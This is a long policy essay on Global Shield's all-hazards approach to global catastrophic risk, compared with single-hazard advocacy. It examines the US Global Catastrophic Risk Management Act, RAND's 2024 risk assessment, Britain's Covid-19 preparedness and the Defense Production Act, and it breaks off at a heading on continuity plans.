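# Global Shield's all-hazards approach to global catastrophic risk policy

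## What Global Shield argues, and the case for single-issue advocacy

Global Shield is a nonprofit that lobbies national governments to reduce global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back human civilization worldwide. Its staff want governments to handle artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war and other extreme threats within one framework, with a shared assessment of the risks, officials responsible for them, and plans written in advance. Many other campaigners focus on a single threat.

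Jared Brown co-founded Global Shield and is its executive director. He previously worked on emergency management and homeland security at the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, and then advised the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. His profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, *Jared Brown*) lists him as director of US and international policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown (2025) told the Senate banking committee that Global Shield exists to help the nation manage such risk.

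The organization began with the United States and Australia, where its branch Global Shield Australia writes submissions to government consultations. It also works on NATO. According to *Jobe Solomon*, a contributor profile at the London defense institute RUSI, Global Shield's director of NATO policy is a former Pentagon official whose task is to turn members' resilience commitments under Article 3 of the alliance's treaty into enforceable standards.

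Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, helped pay for Global Shield's launch. Its *Reducing global risks* records a $550,000 grant, from six members and a pooled fund, to fill an urgent gap. *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*, from the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists two grants worth $2.32 million over two years, filed under advanced AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy therefore funds Global Shield from budgets for specific hazards, although Global Shield argues for a single framework covering all of them.

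A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pathogen, a nuclear exchange or a failing AI system. An all-hazards approach uses one set of institutions, plans and capabilities to assess and prepare for many hazards. The phrase comes from emergency management. American officials adopted it in the years after President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1979, as they merged separate plans for nuclear attack, floods and earthquakes.

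The threshold for calling an event a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* sets it at the loss of a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. It reserves "existential risk" for threats that could plausibly cause human extinction or drastically and permanently curtail social progress. The choice of threshold matters a good deal in the dispute over single-issue work.

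### From advocacy to lower risk

Global Shield's requests to governments imply a theory of change, meaning a series of steps by which an organization expects its work to achieve its goal. Advocates persuade legislators to pass a law that requires the government to assess catastrophic risks regularly. A named official is responsible for acting on the findings and gets plans written and capabilities built, which reduces the risk. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025), which concerns cyber security, shows the middle steps most clearly. The branch asks for a national assessment of cyber risk that covers catastrophic cases, so that the findings can inform response plans and show where the government needs to build capabilities and clarify roles.

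For its advocacy to become law, a small nonprofit like Global Shield must get legislators to act on events that most of them will never see. *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says this is hard because political systems often give policy-makers too little reason to think about emerging or long-term issues, especially where vested interests are at stake. There is some evidence that it can be done. Founders Pledge reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to mandate a new review of continuity planning, the arrangements that keep essential government functions running during and after a disaster. But Founders Pledge funds Global Shield, which gives it a reason to present the group's work favorably, and it does not separate Global Shield's contribution from anyone else's.

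Once a law exists, officials still have to write an assessment that covers the right hazards. In New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson (2025) examined a draft government briefing on long-term resilience to hazards. They praised its emphasis on looking ahead, but found that it focused on familiar local natural hazards and left out global catastrophic risk. They wanted it to include large-scale nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions with global effects, and bioengineered pandemics. It seems that officials assess the hazards they already know how to assess unless the law names the others. They also have to repeat the assessment regularly, since anything written about AI is out of date within a year or two.

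Giving the findings to a designated official assumes that the official has rank, staff and some control over the budget. CSER lists several weaknesses of public administrations in this area, including slow responses to new issues, a poor culture of risk management, and a lack of technical expertise. Appointing one official addresses the complaint that nobody is responsible, but does much less about the missing expertise.

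Plans then need money, practice and the cooperation of people outside government. Global Shield Australia asks for exercises with industry. It also wants unclassified summaries of the risk assessment, arguing that crisis plans depend partly on people who took no part in the classified drafting.

Whether plans and capabilities lower the risk depends on the hazard. Risk is roughly the likelihood of an event multiplied by its consequences, and most preparedness aims to reduce the consequences. The event may also begin in another country, where a national plan has no force.

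The chain's length makes it more likely to fail. If each of its five links held with a probability of 70 percent, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 17 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is only illustrative, and the links are surely correlated, since a government that appoints a strong official will probably fund the plans too. Still, a statute that directly forbids or licenses a dangerous activity can fail at fewer points.

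### The arguments for one framework

Much of the published case comes from Rumtin Sepasspour, who in 2023 wrote GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* and an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on man-made threats. His profile as a research affiliate at CSER, the Cambridge centre, lists earlier posts as a policy officer in the Australian prime minister's department and as a defense intelligence analyst. He wrote both pieces under his own name for other publishers, and they are not statements of Global Shield's position.

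Sepasspour (2023), in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, starts from shared risk drivers, conditions that raise several risks at once. He argues that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather seem like separate threats but stem from geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. Space weather fits this claim awkwardly because rivalry between states does not cause solar storms, though growth and technology make societies more dependent on the power grids that such storms damage. Global Shield also emphasizes shared drivers. The opening lines of its May 2026 briefing, reproduced in Reletter's *Global Shield's Newsletter*, compare the drivers of global risk to tectonic plates that keep moving beneath the shocks people feel. RAND (2024), in research for the US government, also found factors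 common to the hazards it studied.

It is hard to dispute that such drivers exist, but less clear what a national risk office could do about them. The usual response to great-power rivalry is diplomacy, and Founders Pledge funds some of that separately, including $429,000 for a forum to coordinate unofficial dialogues among the United States, Russia and China. The existence of these drivers therefore supports looking at the hazards together more strongly than it supports assessments, officials and plans as the remedy.

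Hazards also act on one another. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a briefing note on how disasters cascade, started with 302 hazards that the council had listed with the United Nations disaster risk office, and used a literature review, an expert survey and consultations to narrow them to ten with the potential to escalate globally. The note treats climate change and AI separately, as the processes most able to create, modify or amplify other hazards. AI could increase biological risk, for example. The Strategist's *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community’s radar* cites a forecast by biorisk experts of an 8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen could kill more than a hundred million people by 2050, and adds that AI might bring the date forward. A body responsible only for health could miss what is happening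 in AI laboratories, and an AI regulator may know little about pathogens. But the same evidence also supports single-issue advocacy, because if AI amplifies other hazards, a campaigner who works on AI alone is already reducing several risks.

The argument from shared measures is stronger. GCRI complains that policy often addresses one risk at a time and so misses ways to address several together. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and has an expected benefit of 4 units each against nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and a pandemic. A defense or health ministry that counted only its own hazard would reject the measure, even though the total benefit of 12 units exceeds the cost. Only someone responsible for all three hazards is likely to add up the benefits. Continuity planning is the standard example of such a measure, and Founders Pledge calls it the first cornerstone of resilience to all hazards.

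General preparedness also gives some protection against threats that nobody has foreseen. A government that can distribute food, restore power and keep its chain of command intact will be better placed to respond to a disaster, whatever the cause. How far this protection extends is open to question. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, observes that Australia has historically built its capabilities for common hazards and then adapted them when a catastrophe came. The group thinks the national government should instead focus mainly on catastrophic hazards, because most of the risk comes from them. Equipment and habits that suit a flood may fail in a disaster a hundred times larger, in which case general preparedness protects less against unforeseen threats than the phrase "all-hazards" implies.

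Gaps between agencies are another problem. Each ministry looks after its own hazards, so a threat that belongs to none of them, or to several, may get no attention. The Strategist describes catastrophic risk in Australia as "falling through the gaps", with no robust national risk assessment and no certainty that any intelligence agency is giving it the attention it deserves. Global Shield Australia makes the narrower criticism that the country's plan for cyber crises is not connected well enough to its wider crisis arrangements. Sepasspour and Courtney Tee argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that governments should not manage global threats in silos, because the threats do not arise that way. They acknowledged that the alternative involves "the slow, and at times boring work of risk governance." A coordinating office can close such gaps, but it may have little effect if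 it has no power over the ministries it coordinates.

The last argument is political. A bill about catastrophes in general isn't identified with any one group, so members of both parties can support it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* notes that a Republican, Rob Portman, and a Democrat, Gary Peters, together introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Preparedness Act in the Senate. One bill is weak evidence, though, and it may have drawn both parties because it required so little of anyone. A duty to coordinate and plan provokes much less opposition than a duty to hold back a profitable product.

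### The case for working on one hazard

The choice between broad and narrow work depends heavily on how unevenly the total risk is divided among hazards. A general program that cut every catastrophic risk by 5 percent would cut the total by 5 percent. If AI accounted for 60 percent of the total, a program devoted to AI could match that by cutting AI risk by a little over 8 percent. If AI accounted for only 10 percent, the same program would have to cut AI risk in half.

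Some experts think the risk is spread very unevenly across hazards. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI that does not share human aims and one in thirty from engineered pandemics, compared with one in a thousand from nuclear war. These are his own judgments, and they cover only existential risk, the higher of the two thresholds. Nuclear war and ordinary pandemics count for much more if the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, because they could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending civilization. Someone who cares mainly about extinction therefore has a stronger reason to specialize than someone who cares about catastrophes of every size.

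Advocates of the all-hazards approach can answer that deciding whether one hazard dominates requires comparing it with the others. Good Ancestors Policy asks government to consider every hazard and then set priorities by an evidence-based assessment of risk, which would mean building capabilities specifically for the catastrophic ones. On this reading, an all-hazards approach considers every hazard but can still spend far more on some than on others. This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that officials can compare a volcano, for which there is a geological record, with a kind of AI system that does not yet exist. Where they cannot, they may simply describe each hazard in its own chapter without ranking them.

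A single food reserve can help a country through several kinds of catastrophe. A large nuclear war would send soot from burning cities into the upper atmosphere, and a very large volcanic eruption would put sulfur there. Either would dim sunlight and cut harvests across much of the world. A severe pandemic could leave crops standing but keep farm workers, drivers and dockers at home. In each case, stored grain would give a country time to plant other crops, reopen its ports or arrange imports. Reserves would also help in lesser disasters. ALLFED Australia, which works on feeding people through catastrophes, estimates a roughly 80 percent chance that extreme weather on several continents at once will reduce global food output by a tenth this century. Most reserves would run out, however, if sunlight stayed dim for years.

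They do nothing to stop a company from releasing an unsafe AI model. At most they would feed people afterwards, if the harm included broken supply chains. Stopping the release requires legal power over the developer and someone able to test the model before the public gets it. The AI bills before Congress address both needs. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before release.

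Prevention tends to require measures specific to each hazard, while the same measures can often deal with the consequences of several. An all-hazards law could put AI on the national list of risks and make an official responsible for it, but without a statute of the kind Schiff proposes, that official could do little more than warn a developer. Similarly, Founders Pledge supports a tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy what they need to make a pathogen. The tool would not help against an asteroid. Global Shield Australia says it wants policies which "prevent and prepare for all forms of risk", but the all-hazards tradition it draws on is much stronger on preparation than on prevention.

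A broad agenda may also dilute attention. Officials responsible for every hazard can spend their time on the ones they find most comfortable. In a submission to the Australian government, Leong complained that agencies there profess an all-hazards framework but often work only on natural hazards. A campaigner with one subject can master it, learn which clause of a bill matters and notice when a company gets that clause removed. Global Shield's own work suggests that it, too, feels pressure to specialize. Global Shield Australia listed six technology trends that would shape the country's cyber security, all of them concerning AI, and recommended public support for a domestic industry to certify AI systems. Some narrowing was natural because the consultation was about cyber security, but an all-hazards organization still had to argue about a particular hazard in some detail to be useful to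 the officials who had asked.

The usual reply is that the two kinds of work complement each other. If a licensing law halves the chance of an AI disaster and general preparedness halves the harm it would cause, together they leave a quarter of the original risk. Preparedness also helps when the law fails, for instance because the developer is abroad. Founders Pledge seems to take this view, since it funds Global Shield alongside projects on protective equipment and DNA screening.

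The reply is right about what a government should have in place, but it is less helpful to a donor or legislator with a limited budget. By the same arithmetic, either measure alone removes half of the original risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a further quarter of it. Both also draw on the same small pool of money, staff and committee time, and Open Philanthropy's grants to Global Shield came out of programs that could have spent the $2.32 million directly on AI or biosecurity. The best argument for giving Global Shield that money is that few others are asking for the general measures, so a modest sum might still achieve a lot. For AI risk in particular, that argument also depends on officials telling legislators frankly in their assessment when a hazard needs its own law.

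## The US law that requires an assessment of catastrophic risks

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the fullest example of the all-hazards approach in national law. Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defense authorization act. Global Shield launched after the law passed and works to get the government to carry it out.

Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had introduced the bill that June. Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress, urged its passage in the trade publication Breaking Defense because the threats it covered were "extremely consequential but poorly understood". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) approved the bill by voice vote and found, in a report also titled *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, that it would have no regulatory impact. The bill placed no mandate on any company,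 and the Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the work would cost agencies.

### What the Act requires

Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Neither definition has a numerical threshold. The definition of the threats themselves is broader than the one in the bill as introduced, because it also includes anything that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Under that wording, a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for months would count, even if life elsewhere continued as normal.

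The Act gives six examples of such threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, and intentional or accidental harm from emerging technologies. It does not name AI, which falls under emerging technologies. Officials may add other threats because the six are only examples.

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator who heads the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of these risks with senior designees from sixteen groups of officials, from the national security adviser and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to NASA and the Geological Survey. The Secretary's first report to four congressional committees was due by December 23, 2023, and another is due every ten years, so the law does not require a second until December 2033. The bill as introduced required only one assessment, and the Senate committee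 improved it by adding the repeat, but ten years is a long time for AI.

The U.S. Code requires each report to include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The report must do the same for the most worrying individual threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", list even very unlikely threats, and forecast whether the total risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as Portman and Peters introduced it, would also have required an unclassified report and a review of how well intelligence collection and early-warning systems work, and would have given the Director of National Intelligence a role. The enacted text omits all of these, along with a report on continuity plans, on which Global Shield later sought a separate review.

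The second half of the Act is about keeping people alive after a disaster. Federal Interagency Operational Plans describe how agencies work together in an emergency, and the Secretary must add to each plan an annex with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* list those needs as food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The threshold is much lower than a global catastrophe, because the annexes cover any "catastrophic incident", a term broad enough to include a very large earthquake in one region.

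The annexes are demanding because the U.S. Code requires planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, that state and local governments are hit just as hard or barely functioning, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. Ordinary federal planning makes milder assumptions. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) describes federal agencies supporting state governments at their request, and it treats coordination with the military as necessary to the response. An annex that met the Act's assumptions could not rely on state governments or the military, so FEMA could hardly produce one by relabeling an existing plan.

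Within a year of adding the annex, FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy. Within a year of the exercise, the Secretary must report to Congress on it. The Secretary must also recommend steps to close gaps in preparedness and any new legal powers that agencies need. But the Act sets no date for the annex itself, so these deadlines may never take effect. The original bill had a fixed timetable. If Congress had enacted it unchanged on the same day as the Act, the strategy would have been due in December 2023, an implementation plan in March 2024, the exercise by March 2025 and the final report by March 2026.

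### Whether anyone is in charge

The Act does not create the designated official that Global Shield's model calls for. It names the Secretary and the Administrator, who hold high rank, but gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary cannot use the Act to make the Pentagon or the health department change a plan or move money. The Act makes the Secretary responsible for a report but does not specify who is responsible for reducing the risk.

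FEMA's position is no stronger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, the agency leads the federal response to disasters that the president declares under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law. It coordinates the response to other incidents if the president or the Secretary assigns it that role. An accident with an advanced AI system might well be one of these other incidents, at least at first.

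Portman and Peters had proposed that the president set up an interagency committee within 90 days, co-chaired by a senior representative of the president and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience. This would not have put a single official in charge either, but a chair who speaks for the president can settle disputes between departments. The Senate committee kept this arrangement in its amended bill, but the enacted version omits it and divides the substantive work across the government, with one department handling the paperwork.

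### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and FEMA asked a federally funded research center, which the policy research organization RAND runs for DHS, to do the assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues published the results in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), about ten months after the statutory deadline. RAND announced the study in its October 31 newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

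Specialists each summarized what is known about one hazard's likelihood, consequences and causes, and how it might change over the next decade. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capability, according to the research brief by Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues. They then compared the hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence was. They gave probabilities only where they thought it feasible, and one part of the full report is headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities".

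| Hazard | Likelihood | Next ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
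| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Rising | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on timing and global effects |

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk has been increasing overall and will probably continue to increase. Their summary does not quantify the total risk, although the Act calls for a cumulative estimate. The Act allows an exception where estimates for individual threats are not feasible, but this exception does not cover the cumulative estimate.

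The analysts had good reason not to give a total probability, because it would depend almost entirely on which nuclear estimate they picked. An 80 percent chance of nuclear war in a century, spread evenly, would be about 38 percent over the Act's 30-year period, though not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. The hazards with the best estimates would add the least to the total. Over the same 30 years, the supervolcano figure comes to about 0.2 percent and the figure for the largest asteroids to about 0.0003 percent.

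The risk from AI was even harder to assess, because the likelihood of a catastrophe depends on decisions people have yet to make about how to build and use these systems, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. AI could cause harm through a pandemic or a war, or more directly, by destabilizing economies and governments or leaving people without control over their own affairs. An analyst would need to know how likely each route is and how much of the harm is already counted in the estimates for pandemics and war. Willis and colleagues therefore judged that the AI risk appears to be increasing, but that nobody could say with any confidence by how much.

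This is a particular problem for the all-hazards approach, because its defenders tell single-issue campaigners that a shared assessment will show which hazards deserve the most attention. The first US attempt at such an assessment could not rank the hazard the two sides disagree about most.

In another respect, the study supports Global Shield's case. Willis and colleagues found that four factors determine how the risks are changing: the rate and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures in human development that threaten the stability of societies, and interactions among the hazards. The first three are the kind of risk drivers Global Shield emphasizes, the fourth is a direct reason not to study the hazards separately, and no single agency is responsible for any of the four.

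The study's advice, however, is much more specific to each hazard. The brief by Moon and colleagues has a section on fitting risk management to specific hazards, and the measures in the main report differ by hazard. To make a catastrophe less likely, Willis and colleagues list deflecting asteroids, cutting nuclear arsenals, slowing greenhouse gas emissions, vaccinating against the most likely diseases, and developing safe AI systems or pausing development until safety protocols exist. They know of no credible way to do this for supervolcanoes. The measures on this list have almost nothing in common, but the measures for limiting harm overlap more. Evacuation appears under asteroids, nuclear war and supervolcanoes, and public warnings appear under asteroids and supervolcanoes.

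For AI they marked response and recovery as "not applicable", because it is uncertain how a catastrophe would unfold. That goes too far, since if an AI system disabled the power grid, people would need water and food as in any other blackout, and the annexes the Act requires are meant for that situation. But nobody can write a detailed recovery plan for a disaster whose form is unknown, and an AI catastrophe in which people lost control of their institutions might leave no government to carry one out.

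Their recommendations have a similar problem. They advise governments to develop plans when assessments rest on adequate evidence, and to adapt planning where uncertainty cannot be resolved. An official who followed only the first recommendation would plan for asteroids well before AI. The second matters more for AI but is harder to turn into instructions an agency can follow.

### What the government has delivered

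In September 2024, weeks before the RAND study came out, Global Shield held a policy summit on global catastrophic risk. According to Founders Pledge, members of Congress met representatives of FEMA, RAND and other organizations to discuss how the government was carrying out the Act and what Congress could do next. Because the Act sets few deadlines, it was useful for the people who wrote it to meet those who had to carry it out. The summit cannot have led to the RAND study, which DHS and FEMA had already commissioned, and Founders Pledge names no decision that resulted from the meeting.

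By December 2026, the clearest achievement under the Act was that assessment, which was late and lacked a cumulative estimate. It is less clear whether the Secretary has met the duty to report to Congress. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, treated the RAND study as the department's own publication. But RAND's researchers wrote that their results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion, and Founders Pledge describes the study as the basis for a separate DHS report to Congress. The Act does not require DHS to publish such a report, so the committees may have one that the public has not seen. The duty remains in force, according to the U.S. Code's *Report Required*, updated in September 2026.

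There is no public evidence that the annexes exist. FEMA issued its plan for response and recovery in March 2023, three months after the Act became law. The plan has seven functional annexes, such as logistics and communications, and lists five more for particular incidents: food and agriculture, biological, power outage, nuclear or radiological, and oil or chemical. None is the annex on basic needs that the Act describes. FEMA reviews the plan every four years, so the next natural time to add one is 2027. FEMA may already have written a restricted annex.

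Until the annex exists, neither the exercise nor the report that follows it can be overdue. FEMA does run large national exercises. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that the 2022 exercise simulated an earthquake and tsunamis in the Pacific Northwest and that a later one concerns a major cyber incident. Either could test parts of a strategy for basic needs, but the Act calls for an exercise built around the annex. The Secretary's recommendations to Congress also have no deadline, and RAND's general advice to governments cannot replace a department's account of the powers it lacks.

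DHS has fallen short on a similar task, its periodic review of homeland security strategy. *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS had not fully met 10 of 21 legal requirements for the 2023 edition. This is not direct evidence about the annexes, but it suggests that listing required contents in a law does not reliably ensure their inclusion unless someone checks. A similar audit of compliance with the catastrophic risk law would settle most of what is now unclear.

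### Britain's experience with risk assessment

The United Kingdom has assessed national risks for much longer. Its government keeps a classified assessment covering accidents, natural hazards and attacks, and since 2008 has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, score its likelihood and impact, and assign a lead department to prepare for it. This is close to what Global Shield wants from other countries.

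The system had ranked pandemics near the top of its list for years before Covid-19. The 2017 register warned that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain. It treated new infectious diseases as a separate risk, with a worst case of several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, which was a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people there.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario and had planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for stopping its spread, so the UK had no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly. The Inquiry also criticized the weak link between assessing risks and making plans. The government's only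 pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and responsibility for emergencies was spread across a complicated set of committees and departments. A 2016 exercise had exposed serious gaps, many of which remained when the virus arrived.

Britain therefore had most of what the all-hazards approach relies on, including a regular assessment and departments responsible for acting on it, but still prepared badly for a hazard it had ranked highly. This was partly because its plans depended on the details of one imagined event. The American annexes avoid this problem to some extent because they start from the loss of services, whatever the cause. But they also assume a particular kind of disaster, one in which infrastructure has failed. The power and water stayed on during Covid-19, so an annex of that kind would have done little to slow the spread of infection.

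The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, and reviewing the pandemic strategy and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended creating an independent statutory body to examine preparedness. The American law has a ten-year cycle and no independent examiner. The Inquiry wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise, whereas Legis1 notes that the results of the American national exercises are not made public.

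## Emergency production and continuity of government in the United States

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires officials to plan for disasters but gives them no power to obtain the goods they would need to carry out those plans. To obtain such goods, the government relies heavily on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that American industry could supply the Korean War. In his Senate testimony of May 22, 2025, Brown asked Congress to renew the Defense Production Act and change how agencies use it.

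### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The Defense Department reportedly uses this power hundreds of thousands of times a year. The president can also control the distribution of a material across the civilian market, but must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense.

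Title III pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments. A promise to buy goods that a company has not yet made lowers the risk of building a factory. Title VII covers voluntary agreements that let competing firms share stock figures or divide up deliveries without the usual risk of breaking antitrust law. FEMA set one up for medical supplies in August 2020, about five months after President Trump declared Covid-19 a national emergency.

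Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four of the Act's seven parts expire in 1953, including those that granted the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages.

Brown called what remains "a core instrument" because federal plans depend on it in every worst case he named: a major war, a pandemic that kills millions of Americans, a chemical or biological attack on a city, and a catastrophic hurricane or earthquake. He did not mention AI in that list. The Act can do little about an unsafe model that a company has already released, but President Biden used its information-gathering powers in an October 2023 order to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

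### Brown's five recommendations

Brown's main complaint was that agencies plan as if industry could produce whatever they ordered. Agencies may have the legal power to order something that industry lacks the machines or workers to make, and they often don't know what their suppliers can produce.

His first recommendation was to renew and modernize the Act, because supply chains are far more complex than in 1950. His second was to simplify the procedure for voluntary agreements so that agencies would use them more. He also wanted to revive the National Defense Executive Reserve, a Cold War program in which people from industry trained with an agency in peacetime and joined it in a crisis, but whose units agencies have since closed. This recommendation probably best fits his complaint, since an engineer who has run a factory can tell planners what it could make in six months. The reserve also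 creates a conflict of interest, because reservists may come from the companies that would win the contracts.

The other two recommendations concern oversight. Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee in 2009 to coordinate agencies' use of the law, but Brown said the committee had failed to report regularly and lacked effective leadership. He asked for senior officials and enough resources to run it, and for a secure registry of every use of the Act. Any new attempt to fix coordination through the committee needs to give it more authority than it received in 2009.

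Brown did not estimate the cost of any of the five. None would directly add production capacity, although better plans might help the government identify where it should pay for more.

### Critics and the fight over renewal

*Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025), a memo for the Hudson Institute, found that the Act had filled gaps in particular emergencies but had a mixed record of making lasting improvements to the defense industry. According to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service overview, some analysts think the Defense Production Act needlessly distorts markets. Some members of Congress opposed President Biden's use of it for clean energy, while others had wanted President Trump to invoke it sooner against Covid-19.

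The current administration's spending strengthens the complaint about overreach. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced money from a $1 billion fund that Congress provided in 2025 without written instructions for its use. In the weeks before the midterm elections, the administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline whose supporters included a Republican congressman in a tossup race, and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. It had earlier set aside up to $425 million for coal plants.

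The broad idea of national defense that makes the Act useful against many hazards also lets each administration spend the money on industries it favors, which is a problem for Global Shield's argument. Brown's registry would make such spending easier to follow, but these projects were already public and went ahead anyway.

*H.R. 7688* (2026), a House bill with Republican Warren Davidson and Democrat Joyce Beatty among its sponsors, addresses some of this. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41-0 in April. The bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and give the interagency committee's executive director authority to coordinate priority orders, which goes some way toward what Brown wanted. It would also limit those orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would restrain presidents somewhat, but it could also stop an agency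 from using a priority order to fill a stockpile before a disaster. In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed attaching the text to the annual defense authorization bill. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August.

Congress has extended the Defense Production Act for short periods, but it let most of the Act lapse on September 30, 2025, before restoring it that November. During the lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though they could arguably place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that the power to make voluntary agreements does not expire.

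The Act's latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs to December 11, 2026. It is part of a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed in early September. The same law bars the Pentagon from starting production of items that had no production funding in fiscal 2026 or earlier, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress had not settled spending for 2027 by late November, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026). Without another extension or a full renewal, most of the Act will lapse again within days.

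### One power in two emergencies

The Act worked under fairly good conditions during Covid-19. In April 2020 the health department gave General Motors a $489 million priority contract for 30,000 ventilators. GM worked with Ventec, a small company that already had a suitable design, and delivered the last machines around the start of September. The worst of the spring shortage had passed by then, but five months was quick for a company that had never made a ventilator.

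If a solar storm or a coordinated attack destroyed thirty large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations, transmission lines and cities, replacing them could take years. Each can weigh more than a hundred tons, and manufacturers build most to order. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks. The United States imports most of its supply, and its priority orders do not bind factories in other countries, such as South Korea.

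The legal authority used for ventilators covers transformers almost completely, so the president could use the same kind of contract without a new statute. The administration has already formally found under the Act that transformers are "essential to the national defense", Roll Call reports.

Supplier data gathered for one emergency is only partly useful in another, although the practice of gathering it applies more widely. A list of companies that make ventilator valves for a pandemic does not help find transformer steel after a grid failure, but both emergencies require information about electronics and freight.

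Trained staff are a better example of a shared asset. An official who has placed priority orders for medical supplies already knows the forms, the lawyers and the likely objections, and can learn about transformers from engineers. The government has been losing people with such experience. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that more than 4,300 employees left FEMA in fiscal 2025, when its workforce averaged about 25,000. Probably few of them worked on the Defense Production Act, but those who did would be hard to replace during a disaster.

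Transformers are a different product, made in different factories, and their lead time is much longer. If American plants could build ten of the right transformers a year, a priority order would put the thirty replacements first in line, but the last would still take three years. Utilities that had already ordered transformers would wait longer for theirs. To shorten the delay, the government would have to buy spares or pay for new factories years beforehand, and choose transformers over something else. Congress tends to provide money after a disaster has begun. It has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, and $10 billion of that came in a single law in March 2021, a year into the pandemic.

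The all-hazards argument is strongest here when different causes produce the same shortage. A solar storm, sabotage or a cyberattack could destroy transformers, and spare transformers would help after any of these events, but they would not help in a vaccine shortage.

### Continuity plans and the review

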